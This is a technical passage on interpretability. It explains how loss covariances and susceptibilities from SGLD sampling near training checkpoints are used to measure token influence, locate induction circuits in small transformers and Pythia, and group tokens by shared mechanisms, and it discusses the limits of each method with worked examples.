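$$\hat\chi_i^C = -\frac1r\sum_t D_t\big(\ell_i(w_t) - \bar L(w_t)\big) + \Big(\frac1r\sum_t D_t\Big)\Big(\frac1r\sum_t \big(\ell_i(w'_t) - \bar L(w'_t)\big)\Big)$$

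The averages of the product and of $D_t$ come from the restricted chain. The last factor, the average of the token's loss minus the average loss, comes from the full chain.

So the estimate is not a covariance over either distribution alone. It equals the restricted covariance with its sign reversed, plus

$$\mathbb{E}_C[D]\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{full}}[\ell_i - \bar L] - \mathbb{E}_C[\ell_i - \bar L]\Big)$$

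The extra term follows from the definition, because upweighting a token changes the posterior over all the weights, including the probability that the frozen weights have exactly their trained values. But the term measures how much the token depends on the rest of the network, so the score is a poor measure of how much the token depends on the component alone.

Every component needs its own restricted chains, so even small networks take a lot of compute. Baker and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours each to score the tokens at one checkpoint of four networks with three million weights each. They estimated a cost of about $5,000 per checkpoint for all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B.

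### The link to token-to-token influence

Suppose all the averages come from the restricted chain. Let $K_C(i,j)$ be the covariance of the losses on tokens $i$ and $j$ when only $C$ varies, which makes $K_C$ the loss kernel restricted to that component. The average loss is the mean of the token losses, and covariances add, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}_C(\bar L, \ell_i) = \frac1n \sum_j K_C(i,j)$$

The covariance of token $i$'s loss $\ell_i$ with the average loss $\bar L$ is the mean of row $i$ of the restricted kernel. Its negative is the average Bayesian influence of all the training tokens on token $i$ through the component. Subtracting $\bar L$ from $\ell_i$ turns the score into the mean of the whole kernel minus the mean of row $i$.

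Row averages discard most of the information in the kernel. Two tokens can have the same row average but covary with entirely different tokens, and their averages don't show whether they covary with each other. Comparing their scores across many components recovers part of this information.

### Why the score starts at second order

At a minimum, the gradients of the token losses cancel when averaged, so $\bar L$ has no gradient there. In the earlier Gaussian expansion of the covariance, this removes the gradient term and leaves the trace term as the leading one:

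$$-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\bar L, \ell_i) \approx -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_C\,\Sigma\,H_i\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma = (n\beta H_C + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $H_C$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of the average loss and the token's loss, both restricted to the component's weights. The token's gradient enters only together with the third derivatives of the average loss, in corrections of the same order. Token-to-token influence, by contrast, starts with the product of the two gradients. Without localization, the component score therefore shrinks faster than the influence as $n\beta$ grows. Real checkpoints are not exact minima, so a small gradient of the average loss can bring back a first-order term.

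In the earlier example with linear token losses and gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), two of the three token pairs had a covariance of 1. Every component score in that example is zero because a linear loss has no curvature.

The reverse also happens. A single weight $a$ with average loss $2a^2$ has variance ¼ when $n\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. If two tokens have losses $a^2 + 2a$ and $a^2 - 2a$, up to constants, the covariance of their losses is −0.875, so upweighting one token raises the loss on the other. Yet both have the same component score, −0.25, because the score measures only how sharply each loss curves along the weight, and not the direction in which each token pushes it. This may be an advantage for locating a computation, since two tokens can rely on the same head even when opposite changes to it would lower their losses.

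Gradients also make the score harder to estimate. The loss $a^2 + 2a$ has a correlation of 0.33 with the average loss, while $a^2$ alone would have a correlation of 1. Baker and colleagues used 400 draws per head, from four chains, with a step size of 0.001 and $\gamma = 300$. In the flattest directions, those draws are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, so a correlation has a typical error of 0.13. Individual scores may therefore be imprecise, though patterns over many thousands of tokens can still be clear.

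### Worked example: two components and four tokens

Let the average loss be

$$\bar L = \tfrac12\,(4a^2 + b^2)$$

and treat $a$ and $b$ as two components. With $n\beta = 1$ and no localization, $a$ has variance ¼ and $b$ has variance 1. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 have purely quadratic losses with curvatures (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) along the two weights. A fourth token with curvature (12, 2) brings the average over all four to (4, 1), as the average loss requires.

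When only $a$ varies, the score before centring is minus half the ratio of the token's curvature to the average curvature along $a$. For token 1 that is $-\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac24 = -0.25$. Centring adds the variance of the average loss, which is 0.5 for both components.

| Token | Curvature (a, b) | Before centring (a, b) | Centred, restricted chain (a, b) | Centred, full-chain mean (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
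| 1 | (2, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0.375) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.25, −0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, −0.125) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| 4 | (12, 2) | (−1.5, −1) | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.75, 0) |

We can check the row-average identity for token 1. When only $a$ varies, token 1's covariances with the four tokens are 0.125, 0.125, 0 and 0.75, and their mean is 0.25.

The uncentred scores show which weight each token depends on, and a score of zero means the token doesn't depend on that weight. After centring, token 3 scores 0.5 on $a$, although its loss doesn't involve $a$. In the last column, which follows Baker and colleagues' estimator, the ranking changes. Token 4 depends on $b$ more than any other token does, but its score for $b$ is 0, while tokens 2 and 3 score below zero. This happens because token 4's strong dependence on $a$ affects its score for $b$ through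 the full-chain mean.

### A token-by-head matrix for a small language model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. It was trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so many words span several tokens. The label 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1, counting from zero. Earlier studies of the same network found two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), a current-token head (0:5) and two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), which together form its induction circuit. The other heads of layer 1 mostly predict common short phrases.

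The team drew 20,000 tokens from each of its text collections, which included code, patents, emails and scientific papers. For each layer they built a matrix with one row per token and one column per head, standardized the columns and computed the singular vectors. Each singular vector over heads has a matching one over tokens, so the decomposition pairs a group of heads with a type of text. To interpret the token vectors, they counted how many of the tokens with the largest coefficients were word beginnings, word parts, word endings, spaces, closing brackets or induction tokens.

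The first component explains 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1, and it is nearly uniform across heads. Word endings, induction tokens and closing brackets have positive scores on almost every head, while word beginnings and spaces have negative ones. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned to divide text into words.

Another possible explanation is the estimator itself. A token's full-chain mean is the same for every head, so it adds a nearly uniform pattern to the matrix. Suppose a model has 16 identical components with one weight each, and a token's loss curves 20% more than average along all of them. The restricted covariance gives the token a score of −0.1 on each component, which correctly shows above-average dependence. The full-chain mean adds 0.75, which raises the score to +0.65. A positive score is usually read as suppression, so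 all 16 components would appear to suppress the token even though they help predict it.

Context makes word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets predictable, so their loss plausibly rises most when the whole network is perturbed. The first component could then largely measure this rise. However, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, so the pattern would have to come from the rise in loss under perturbation rather than the initial loss. Recomputing the matrix with every average taken from the restricted chain would settle whether it does. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which groups the tokens of Pythia-14M by their susceptibilities, subtracts each row's mean before clustering, which removes most of any uniform pattern.

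### The induction circuit

The second component explains only 1.8% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, but that is about 40% and 45% of the variance the first component leaves unexplained. Across tokens, it contrasts word endings with induction tokens. The heads with positive loadings are exactly those in the known induction circuit (0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0, and 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1). These heads have more negative scores on induction tokens than the other heads do.

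There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so a chance match is unlikely in either layer. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The circuit occupied different heads in each network, and the second component identified it every time.

| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
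|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This is the strongest result for the method so far, because an independent analysis had already identified the circuit. It also depends less on the full-chain mean than the first component does, since it concerns differences between heads. In *Patterning*, reweighting training tokens by their score on this component either sped up the circuit's formation or largely prevented it.

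Baker and colleagues also conclude that the remaining heads suppress induction tokens, but the evidence for this is weaker. Singular vectors are orthogonal and the first is nearly uniform, so the second must have loadings of both signs. Some heads would therefore appear to oppose the induction circuit even if they had nothing to do with repeated phrases.

The third component has a negative coefficient on closing brackets, the class that includes token C of the running example, and positive loadings on five heads. Earlier ablation experiments had tied three of these heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to bracket matching. Baker and colleagues consider the match less clear than the one for induction, and the role of head 1:4, another of the five, is unclear.

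### Other checks on the scores

The scores vary with context. For head 0:0, the token "to" has mostly positive scores in ordinary English sentences and negative ones inside the LaTeX command `\to`. For head 1:7, a slash in a web address typically has a positive score, while a slash between alternatives, as in "saving/committing", has a negative one.

The scores can also help explain how a head responds to a type of text. Head 0:1 responds much more negatively to code than head 0:0 does. In a sample of 163,000 code tokens, the negative scores of head 0:1 added up to about 60,000 more than those of head 0:0. Single spaces, which make up about a quarter of the sample, account for around 17,000 of the gap.

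Comparisons with more direct measures are less encouraging. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and records how the loss on each token changes. For heads 0:0 and 1:2, on code and on mathematics problems, Baker and colleagues found a negligible correlation between this change and the susceptibility. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but it could equally mean that susceptibilities are a poor guide to which tokens the network would predict worse without the head. Close agreement should not be expected, because ablation makes a large change that pushes the network into unusual states, while SGLD makes small changes near the trained weights. But if susceptibilities measure how much a token depends on a head, they should bear some relation to the effect of removing it.

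They also checked whether a head with negative scores for a token directly raises that token's output probability, by comparing the average score with the head's direct effect on the output through the unembedding. The slopes were tiny and had inconsistent signs. A head can "express" a token in their sense without directly raising its probability, for example by passing information to a later head.

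Another check is to set $n\beta$ to zero, which turns the sampling into Gaussian noise around the trained weights, with no preference for low loss. When *Towards Spectroscopy* did this for Pythia-14M, the first component's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%, and the heads became harder to tell apart. The shape of the loss therefore contributes to the differences between heads, at least in that model.

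Baker and colleagues redrew the 20,000 tokens per collection ten times and found that the components barely changed. This shows that they had enough tokens, but not how much the scores would change with new chains.

### A map of tokens over training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied how these patterns develop. They built one matrix with 260,000 tokens from 13 text collections as rows and all 16 heads of the same network as columns. They mapped the rows using UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. UMAP can distort long distances and show false clusters, so they varied its main setting, the number of neighbours, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any structure that didn't appear across the whole range.

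At the end of training, the map is long and thin, and tokens of the same textual class lie together. Its length follows the first principal component, which explains 95.2% of the variance, and its thickness follows the second, which explains 2.6%. Word endings lie along one side and induction tokens along the other.

Joining the layers makes the induction circuit harder to spot for someone who doesn't already know it. The second component has broadly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1, so sign alone no longer identifies the circuit. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative ones in layer 1.

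According to earlier work, the network's induction heads formed mainly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500. Wang and colleagues compared maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 9,000, induction tokens and word endings were still mixed. By step 17,500 they had separated and the body had thickened. Among the induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between those two checkpoints. This share is calculated from the scores themselves, so distortion by UMAP can't explain the rise. The average scores of induction tokens had already begun to grow slowly around step 2,000, about when another measure showed the early-layer heads and the induction heads beginning to work together.

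The map also shows a fin of spaces and other spacing tokens, which nobody had described in this network. Tokens further out along the fin follow longer runs of spaces, some of them hundreds long. The fin doesn't show up in a plot of the first three components. Its tokens had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network develops some way of distinguishing spaces by how many precede them, possibly spread over many heads.

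That conclusion is tentative, because they have no account of how the network would do the counting. Tokens in long runs of spaces could also have similar scores because their contexts look alike. The small vocabulary makes separate spaces unusually common, so a model with a different tokenizer may not develop a fin. All four seeds have a fin, although in seeds 3 and 4 the spacing tokens never separate from the main body during training. The layout of the map is also very similar across seeds, even though the heads that do a given job differ from seed to seed.

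## Choosing the training checkpoint

A covariance of losses describes the model at one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. In the running example, the losses on tokens A and B may have been uncorrelated until the model learned to continue repeated phrases, and samples drawn around the final weights don't show when they became correlated.

The effect of a training example also depends on when researchers measure it. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and placed a 194-token passage in one row of a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two prose passages had a loss on it about 0.04 lower than models that had seen the other, for all eight random seeds. Speck and Shepard detected no difference at the final step, although their test could have missed effects smaller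 than 0.025 for one passage and 0.079 for the other.

### When two solutions compete

Lee and colleagues argue that influence should change most sharply when a network switches from one solution to another. In Bayesian learning, a simple solution with a higher loss can dominate the posterior at first and later be replaced by a more complex one. This happens because the complex solution's advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$, while its penalty for complexity grows only with $\log n$. Near the switch, both solutions have substantial posterior probability.

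Call the solutions U and V, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu_{i,U}$ be the average loss on token $i$ within U. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

The first two terms average the covariances within each solution. The last term comes from the difference in typical losses between the solutions, and it is largest when the shares are equal.

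Suppose V has an induction circuit and U does not. All the numbers in this example are invented. The average loss on A is 3.0 in U and 1.0 in V, and the average loss on B is 2.5 in U and 1.0 in V, so the product of the differences is 3. The covariance is −0.4 within U, where the two words compete, and +0.1 within V.

| Share of U | Share of V | Average within | Between | Covariance | Bayesian influence |
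|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.27 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, extra weight on B still slightly harms A. The influence changes sign once V's share passes about 13%, and at equal shares it is six times as strong as after the switch.

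The between-solutions term depends only on how much each token's loss differs between U and V. Any two tokens that V predicts better than U covary at the transition, even if the reasons are unrelated. A token that V predicts worse has a harmful influence on those two tokens, and the term is zero for a token that both solutions predict equally well. So a peak identifies the tokens whose loss changed in the transition, and some of them may not use the new mechanism.

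The argument is about a posterior over all the weights, but the sampler explores only the neighbourhood of one checkpoint, $w^*$. In one setting that Lee and colleagues tried on a language model, $n\beta$ was 1,024 and $\gamma$ was 1,000. With those values, a second solution whose average loss is 0.1 lower has an exponent about 102 higher before the localization penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ is subtracted. The penalty cancels that gain at a distance of 0.45. If the two solutions are further apart, then ignoring differences in their volume, the draws will rarely include both and the between-solutions term disappears.

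### Dogs, cats and sparrows

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, which is small enough to analyse exactly. The network learns to map eight objects to 15 features. The objects form a hierarchy in which the top level divides into animals and plants, the animals include mammals and birds, and the mammals include dog and cat.

Such a network learns the broad distinctions first. Each distinction corresponds to a singular mode of the data, a pattern across objects paired with a pattern across features. From a small start $g_0$, the network's strength on a mode with singular value $s$ grows as

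$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g_0}$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. With $g_0 = 0.001$, a mode with $s = 4$ reaches half strength at $1.04\,\tau$ and one with $s = 2$ at $1.90\,\tau$, so the second distinction barely registers until the first is nearly complete.

Giving the dog more weight in training lowers the network's loss on the sparrow while the network is learning to tell animals from plants, but raises it while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds. The effect depends on the inner product of the dog's and sparrow's loss gradients, which in this network is the similarity of their hidden representations times the similarity of their remaining errors. In an example with only three features, "moves", "fur" and "feathers", the dog's target is (1, 1, 0) and the sparrow's is (1, 0, 1).

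- Early on, the outputs are near zero, so the errors are close to the targets. Their inner product is 1, and the dog helps.
- Once the network knows animals only as a group, it predicts (1, ½, ½) for both. The errors are (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), with an inner product of −½. The dog now pulls the shared prediction towards fur, which harms the sparrow.
- Once the network separates mammals from birds, the errors vanish and so does the influence.

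This calculation leaves out curvature, but the sampler settings that worked best here had a high $\gamma$, which brings the covariance close to the inner product of the gradients.

Lee and colleagues compared three curves over training: the covariance estimate at each checkpoint, a formula derived from the modes, and the change in loss after retraining without the dog. All three show the same pattern of peaks and sign changes, and the peaks occur when the hidden representations of the objects branch apart. The covariance curve agrees partly because Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining curve. But the formula uses no sampler, and it has the same sign changes.

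The Hessian formula with dampening, computed at each checkpoint, also gives influences that change during training. The formula has no term for a second solution, so the experiment supports the claim that influence depends on the stage of training but does not confirm the two-solution explanation.

A further test removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at every 200th epoch, and summed the change in loss over each window. For the cat, removing the dog did the most damage around epoch 3,000, when the dog is most helpful according to the covariance, and helped most around epoch 6,000, at the harmful peak. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, consistent with its more distant relation to the dog. Removing an example during its peak window therefore does the most damage only when the peak is helpful. The loss was measured only during each window, so the test doesn't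 show whether the damage lasted.

### Delimiters and repeated phrases in Pythia

For language, Lee and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They sampled 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile, computed the loss correlation between every pair of tokens, and averaged the correlations by textual class, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

Mutual influence among induction tokens, the class that includes A and B, starts to strengthen at about step 128, grows for roughly 30,000 steps, and then declines. Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that the induction circuit in Pythia models follows a similar timetable.

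Opening and closing delimiters help each other very early in training, but soon they hurt each other. At first, the network learns only that some punctuation is likely, so it benefits from both kinds of bracket. Later it must tell them apart. When Lee and colleagues split the delimiters by type, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other again for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. The average over all delimiters hides this difference between types, so it would mislead anyone studying token C, a closing parenthesis.

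These curves show how the losses of nearby networks vary together at each stage. Without retraining, they don't show that more closing brackets at step 1,000 would have slowed the learning of opening ones. The sampling also used four short chains of 200 draws each, with no burn-in. With a step size of 10⁻⁶ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the plain update would need about 2,000 steps to settle along flat directions, although the preconditioned sampler used here changes that figure for each weight. The dynamics were similar at the other settings tried, but those settings differed by a factor of at most four.

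Since the public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000, Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They collected losses on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first, so that copying is the only way to predict anything. The correlation between repeated segments of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while correlations involving non-repeated segments stayed low. The attention heads' scores on a standard test of induction began to rise just before the correlation between repeated segments did.

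The flat correlations between non-repeated segments are the most convincing part of this result, because a fault in the sampler would probably have changed them too.

Lee and colleagues retrained a transformer with three million weights, multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window and varying when that window fell (the paper mentions five runs but lists six windows). Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. A window at steps 2,000–2,500 made little difference. With windows at 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500, the heads formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000. In the model trained without extra weight, the influence between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and quickly after that, so it predicted which windows would work.

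All the runs used the same initialization and data order, so it is unclear how much the effective window would move with another seed. The influence curve may also be no better a predictor than the induction score or closeness to when the heads would have formed anyway. The experiment does show that the same tokens can help or hinder depending on when in training the model gets more of them.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports that a related measure also changed sign at a transition outside language. The measure was a susceptibility for the data distribution, and the transition came when a transformer learning to simulate colliding grains became able to resolve collisions.

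### Checkpoints that are not minima

Early checkpoints are rarely minima of the training loss. The covariance is still the exact response of the local posterior to extra weight on a token, because this identity doesn't require a minimum, but the draws no longer centre on the checkpoint. If the average loss has slope $g$ along an otherwise flat direction, the localization term balances the slope at a distance of $n\beta g/\gamma$ downhill, and the draws centre there. Their standard deviation in that direction is $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

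For a slope of 0.1, the settings Lee and colleagues tried on Pythia-14M shift the draws by quite different amounts. With $n\beta = 256$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the shift is 0.026, less than the draws' spread of 0.032. With $n\beta = 1{,}024$ and $\gamma = 500$, the shift is 0.20, more than four times the spread of 0.045. In the second case, the covariance in effect describes networks trained a little further than the checkpoint, and the draws can have a lower average loss than the checkpoint.

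Some checkpoints lie near saddles, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $n\beta$ times the magnitude of that curvature, the draws move away from the checkpoint on either side, and different chains may settle in different solutions. This is one case where the two-solution term could appear in a local posterior.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* removes the slope by replacing the training loss in the posterior with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered network. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. A covariance from these draws still measures the response to adding a token's loss, but the loss is added to an objective that holds the network to its current predictions. This covariance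 would suit studying which tokens the network treats alike at that stage, but the training loss is the more natural choice for finding out what further training would do.

Even with the replacement, it remains unclear how far the draws should move from the checkpoint. The same work found that on Pythia-1B, standard localization let each weight move by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When localization was tight enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected little except the Gaussian around the checkpoint.

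### How many checkpoints, and how to recognise drift

The final checkpoint is enough to describe how the finished model's losses vary together, though sampling the previous one too is a useful check on stability. Explaining how the model came to behave as it does requires several checkpoints. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) reports that examples seen early and late in training affect the final model more than those in between, which a score from the last checkpoint alone can't reflect.

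Ten to fifteen logarithmically spaced checkpoints are a reasonable start for following influence over a whole run, with more added wherever the influence curve bends. A transition needs at least five checkpoints, because two or three aren't enough to tell a peak from a step. If a transition takes 2,000 steps, that means saving a checkpoint every 400 or 500 steps. Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse for this after step 512, when they are 1,000 steps apart. Each checkpoint needs its own sampling chains, so tracking a few hundred well-chosen tokens rather than a large sample saves compute.

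A score computed at one checkpoint also predicts well only for a limited number of later training steps. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that differentiates the loss back through the training steps. Over 100-step windows, its scores predicted the results of retraining a 152-million-weight model with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full run of a smaller model, the correlation was about 0.2. Inner products of gradients from a single checkpoint had almost no predictive value even over the short windows. Covariances at high $\gamma$ may have the same problem, although nobody has tested them in this setting. Rankings of individual blocks of text also failed to carry over to other seeds, but patterns at the level of data types did. Averages over token classes are therefore safer to follow than single pairs.

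Raw covariances are hard to compare between checkpoints because losses vary more at some stages of training than at others. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) avoids a related problem by measuring how far each example moves the weights towards their final values, which gives every stage the same reference point. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a training example under the same local posterior, then follows the gap between them through fine-tuning. For tokens, the equivalent is to use correlations instead of covariances and compare a class of interest with a control class at the same checkpoint.

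Before taking a change in the curve as real, some checks are worthwhile:

- Run two independent sets of chains at each checkpoint, with the same $\eta$, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ throughout. With 50 effective draws, the change in a single correlation between two checkpoints has a typical error of about 0.20. Averaging over thousands of pairs helps less than it seems to, since all pairs share the same draws.
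- Recompute the correlations from the second half of each chain, and suspect drift if they change. At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, the losses may drift downwards together instead of upwards.
- Include pairs that should not change, as the random non-repeated tokens did in the Pythia-14M experiment. If they move too, suspect the sampler.
- Repeat the measurement at neighbouring checkpoints and at a second value of $\gamma$.
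- Plot the model's ordinary loss on the same tokens. A transition in influence with no visible change in what the model can predict is possible, but it needs stronger evidence.

In their upweighting experiment, Lee and colleagues computed error bands with a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of 100 consecutive draws to preserve the dependence between neighbouring draws. The bands show the noise within the chains but can't reveal a drift that all the chains share.

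## Grouping tokens and reading the groups as shared mechanisms

A table of loss correlations can be used to sort tokens into groups whose losses rise and fall together. Each group can then be interpreted as a set of tokens that the same mechanism predicts. In the running example, A and B would be in the same group because the induction circuit predicts both, and C would be in a different one.

Researchers make this claim with different degrees of confidence. Adam and colleagues say a high covariance shows that two inputs are sensitive to the same weight changes, and they take this as evidence that the network treats the inputs similarly. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which groups tokens by their susceptibilities, goes further and suggests that two uses of the opening bracket in different clusters involve different computational mechanisms.

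### What the theorem proves

The mathematical support comes from Adam and colleagues' theorem about separate weights. Split the weights into two sets, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the training data into two sets, $D_A$ and $D_B$. Assume that every loss in $D_A$ depends only on $w_A$ and every loss in $D_B$ only on $w_B$. The training loss is then a sum of two separate functions:

$$L(w) = L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$$

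The squared distance from the trained weights is a sum over individual weights, so it splits the same way. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the local posterior becomes

$$p(w) \propto \Big[e^{-\beta L_A(w_A) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_A - w_A^*\rVert^2}\Big]\cdot\Big[e^{-\beta L_B(w_B) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_B - w_B^*\rVert^2}\Big]$$

Because the density factors this way, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are independent. For a token $i$ in $D_A$ and a token $j$ in $D_B$, the average of $\ell_i \ell_j$ therefore equals the average of $\ell_i$ times the average of $\ell_j$, so their covariance is zero.

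The assumption covers the whole training set. The two tokens of interest must use different weights, and every other training token must use weights from only one side of that split.

The proof also works for perpendicular directions in weight space, since rotating the axes doesn't change the squared distance. It fails for directions at other angles. For example, two training tokens with losses $\tfrac12 a^2$ and $\tfrac12(a+b)^2$ both depend on the weight $a$, but with $\beta = 1$ and no localization, $a$ and $a+b$ are independent, so the covariance between the losses is zero. Setting $\gamma = 1$ raises the correlation between the losses to 0.17, only because the localization term makes $a$ and $a+b$ dependent.

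Adam and colleagues doubt that mechanisms in real networks use separate weights, partly because of polysemanticity, in which one part of a network responds to several unrelated features. They say that the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. They hope that a version of the kernel for unlimited data would not depend on the coordinates, but they haven't defined one.

### Why the inference does not run backwards

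A nonzero covariance rules out the clean split that the theorem assumes, but it doesn't show that the two tokens share a mechanism. Likewise, a covariance of zero doesn't show that they use separate weights.

Two tokens' losses can depend on the same weight and still have zero covariance. Suppose the losses are $a$ and $a^2$, up to constants, where $a$ is the shared weight, and the posterior is symmetric around $a = 0$. The covariance is $\mathbb{E}[a^3] - \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, and both terms are zero by symmetry. The covariance therefore misses the relationship, even though the first token's loss determines the second's exactly.

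The covariance can also be zero because contributions cancel. Suppose two tokens have losses $a^2 + a$ and $a^2 - a$, where $a$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½. The squared terms contribute +½ to the covariance and the linear terms −½. Both losses rise when $a$ moves far from zero, but small negative values of $a$ lower the first and small positive values lower the second.

The opposite error needs a third token. Let the training loss be

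$$L = \tfrac12\big(a^2 + b^2 + (a+b)^2\big)$$

where the first token depends only on $a$, the second only on $b$, and the third on their sum. With $\beta = 1$ and no localization, the weights have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of −0.5. The third token is responsible, since a draw with high $a$ keeps its loss low only if $b$ is low. Two losses that are linear in $a$ and $b$ would inherit the −0.5 and appear to compete. The losses $\tfrac12 a^2$ and $\tfrac12 b^2$ have a correlation of +0.25 instead, the square of −0.5, and appear to be mildly coupled. With nine copies of the third token, that figure rises to 0.81, although the first two tokens still have no weight in common.

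Predicting many tokens also takes more than one mechanism. A closing bracket that completes a repeated phrase could be such a token. Suppose one group of tokens has loss $\tfrac12 a^2$, another has $\tfrac12 b^2$, and a single token has $\tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with equal variance, the single token has a correlation of 0.71 with each group, and the two groups are uncorrelated. An algorithm that puts every token in exactly one group would lose one of the single token's two correlations.

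By the same arithmetic, general-purpose weights can dominate the correlations between tokens. If each token's loss is the sum of ten independent parts with equal variance, two tokens with nine parts in common have a correlation of 0.9, even if the tenth part is the only one that deals with brackets or repeated phrases. Two tokens that share only a specialised part have a correlation of 0.1. The strongest correlations in the matrix would therefore mislead a researcher looking for specialised mechanisms.

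These examples do not show how often such cases occur in a trained network, and the experiments so far address that question only indirectly.

### Addition and division in one network

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel in a case where they expected separate mechanisms. They trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, giving each task its own vocabulary, until it answered every training example correctly. They then computed the loss kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, and converted each correlation $R$ to a distance of $1 - R$ to map the inputs with UMAP.

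The map has one cluster for addition and another for division. Covariances between the tasks are roughly normal and narrowly spread around zero, while those within a task are much larger and heavy-tailed, so some pairs are far more strongly coupled than others. A single axis, computed from how much each input's loss rises on average under sampling, also separates the tasks. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.931, which means it puts a random addition input and a random division input in the right order 93% of the time.

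A small third cluster contains the divisions with a dividend of zero, where the answer is zero whatever the divisor. The network could plausibly solve these with a shortcut, so the cluster may reflect a real difference in method within one task. Adam and colleagues had not given the kernel any information about this case.

The near-zero covariances match the theorem's prediction for disjoint mechanisms. Cancellation is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to happen in almost every pair. But Adam and colleagues did not check the circuits, and they say that they don't understand the network well enough to know whether it meets the theorem's conditions. The separate vocabularies also guarantee that the tasks use different embedding weights, whether or not they share mechanisms in the layers between. Division modulo a prime becomes subtraction if each nonzero number is replaced by its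 discrete logarithm, so a network could in principle reuse some of its addition machinery. The small covariances suggest that this network does not, at least not in ways that affect the losses.

This is the best controlled of the grouping experiments, but it tests the easier direction, from mechanisms to covariance. It shows that inputs with presumably separate mechanisms have little covariance. For language models, people want to infer from high covariance that inputs share a mechanism.

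### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

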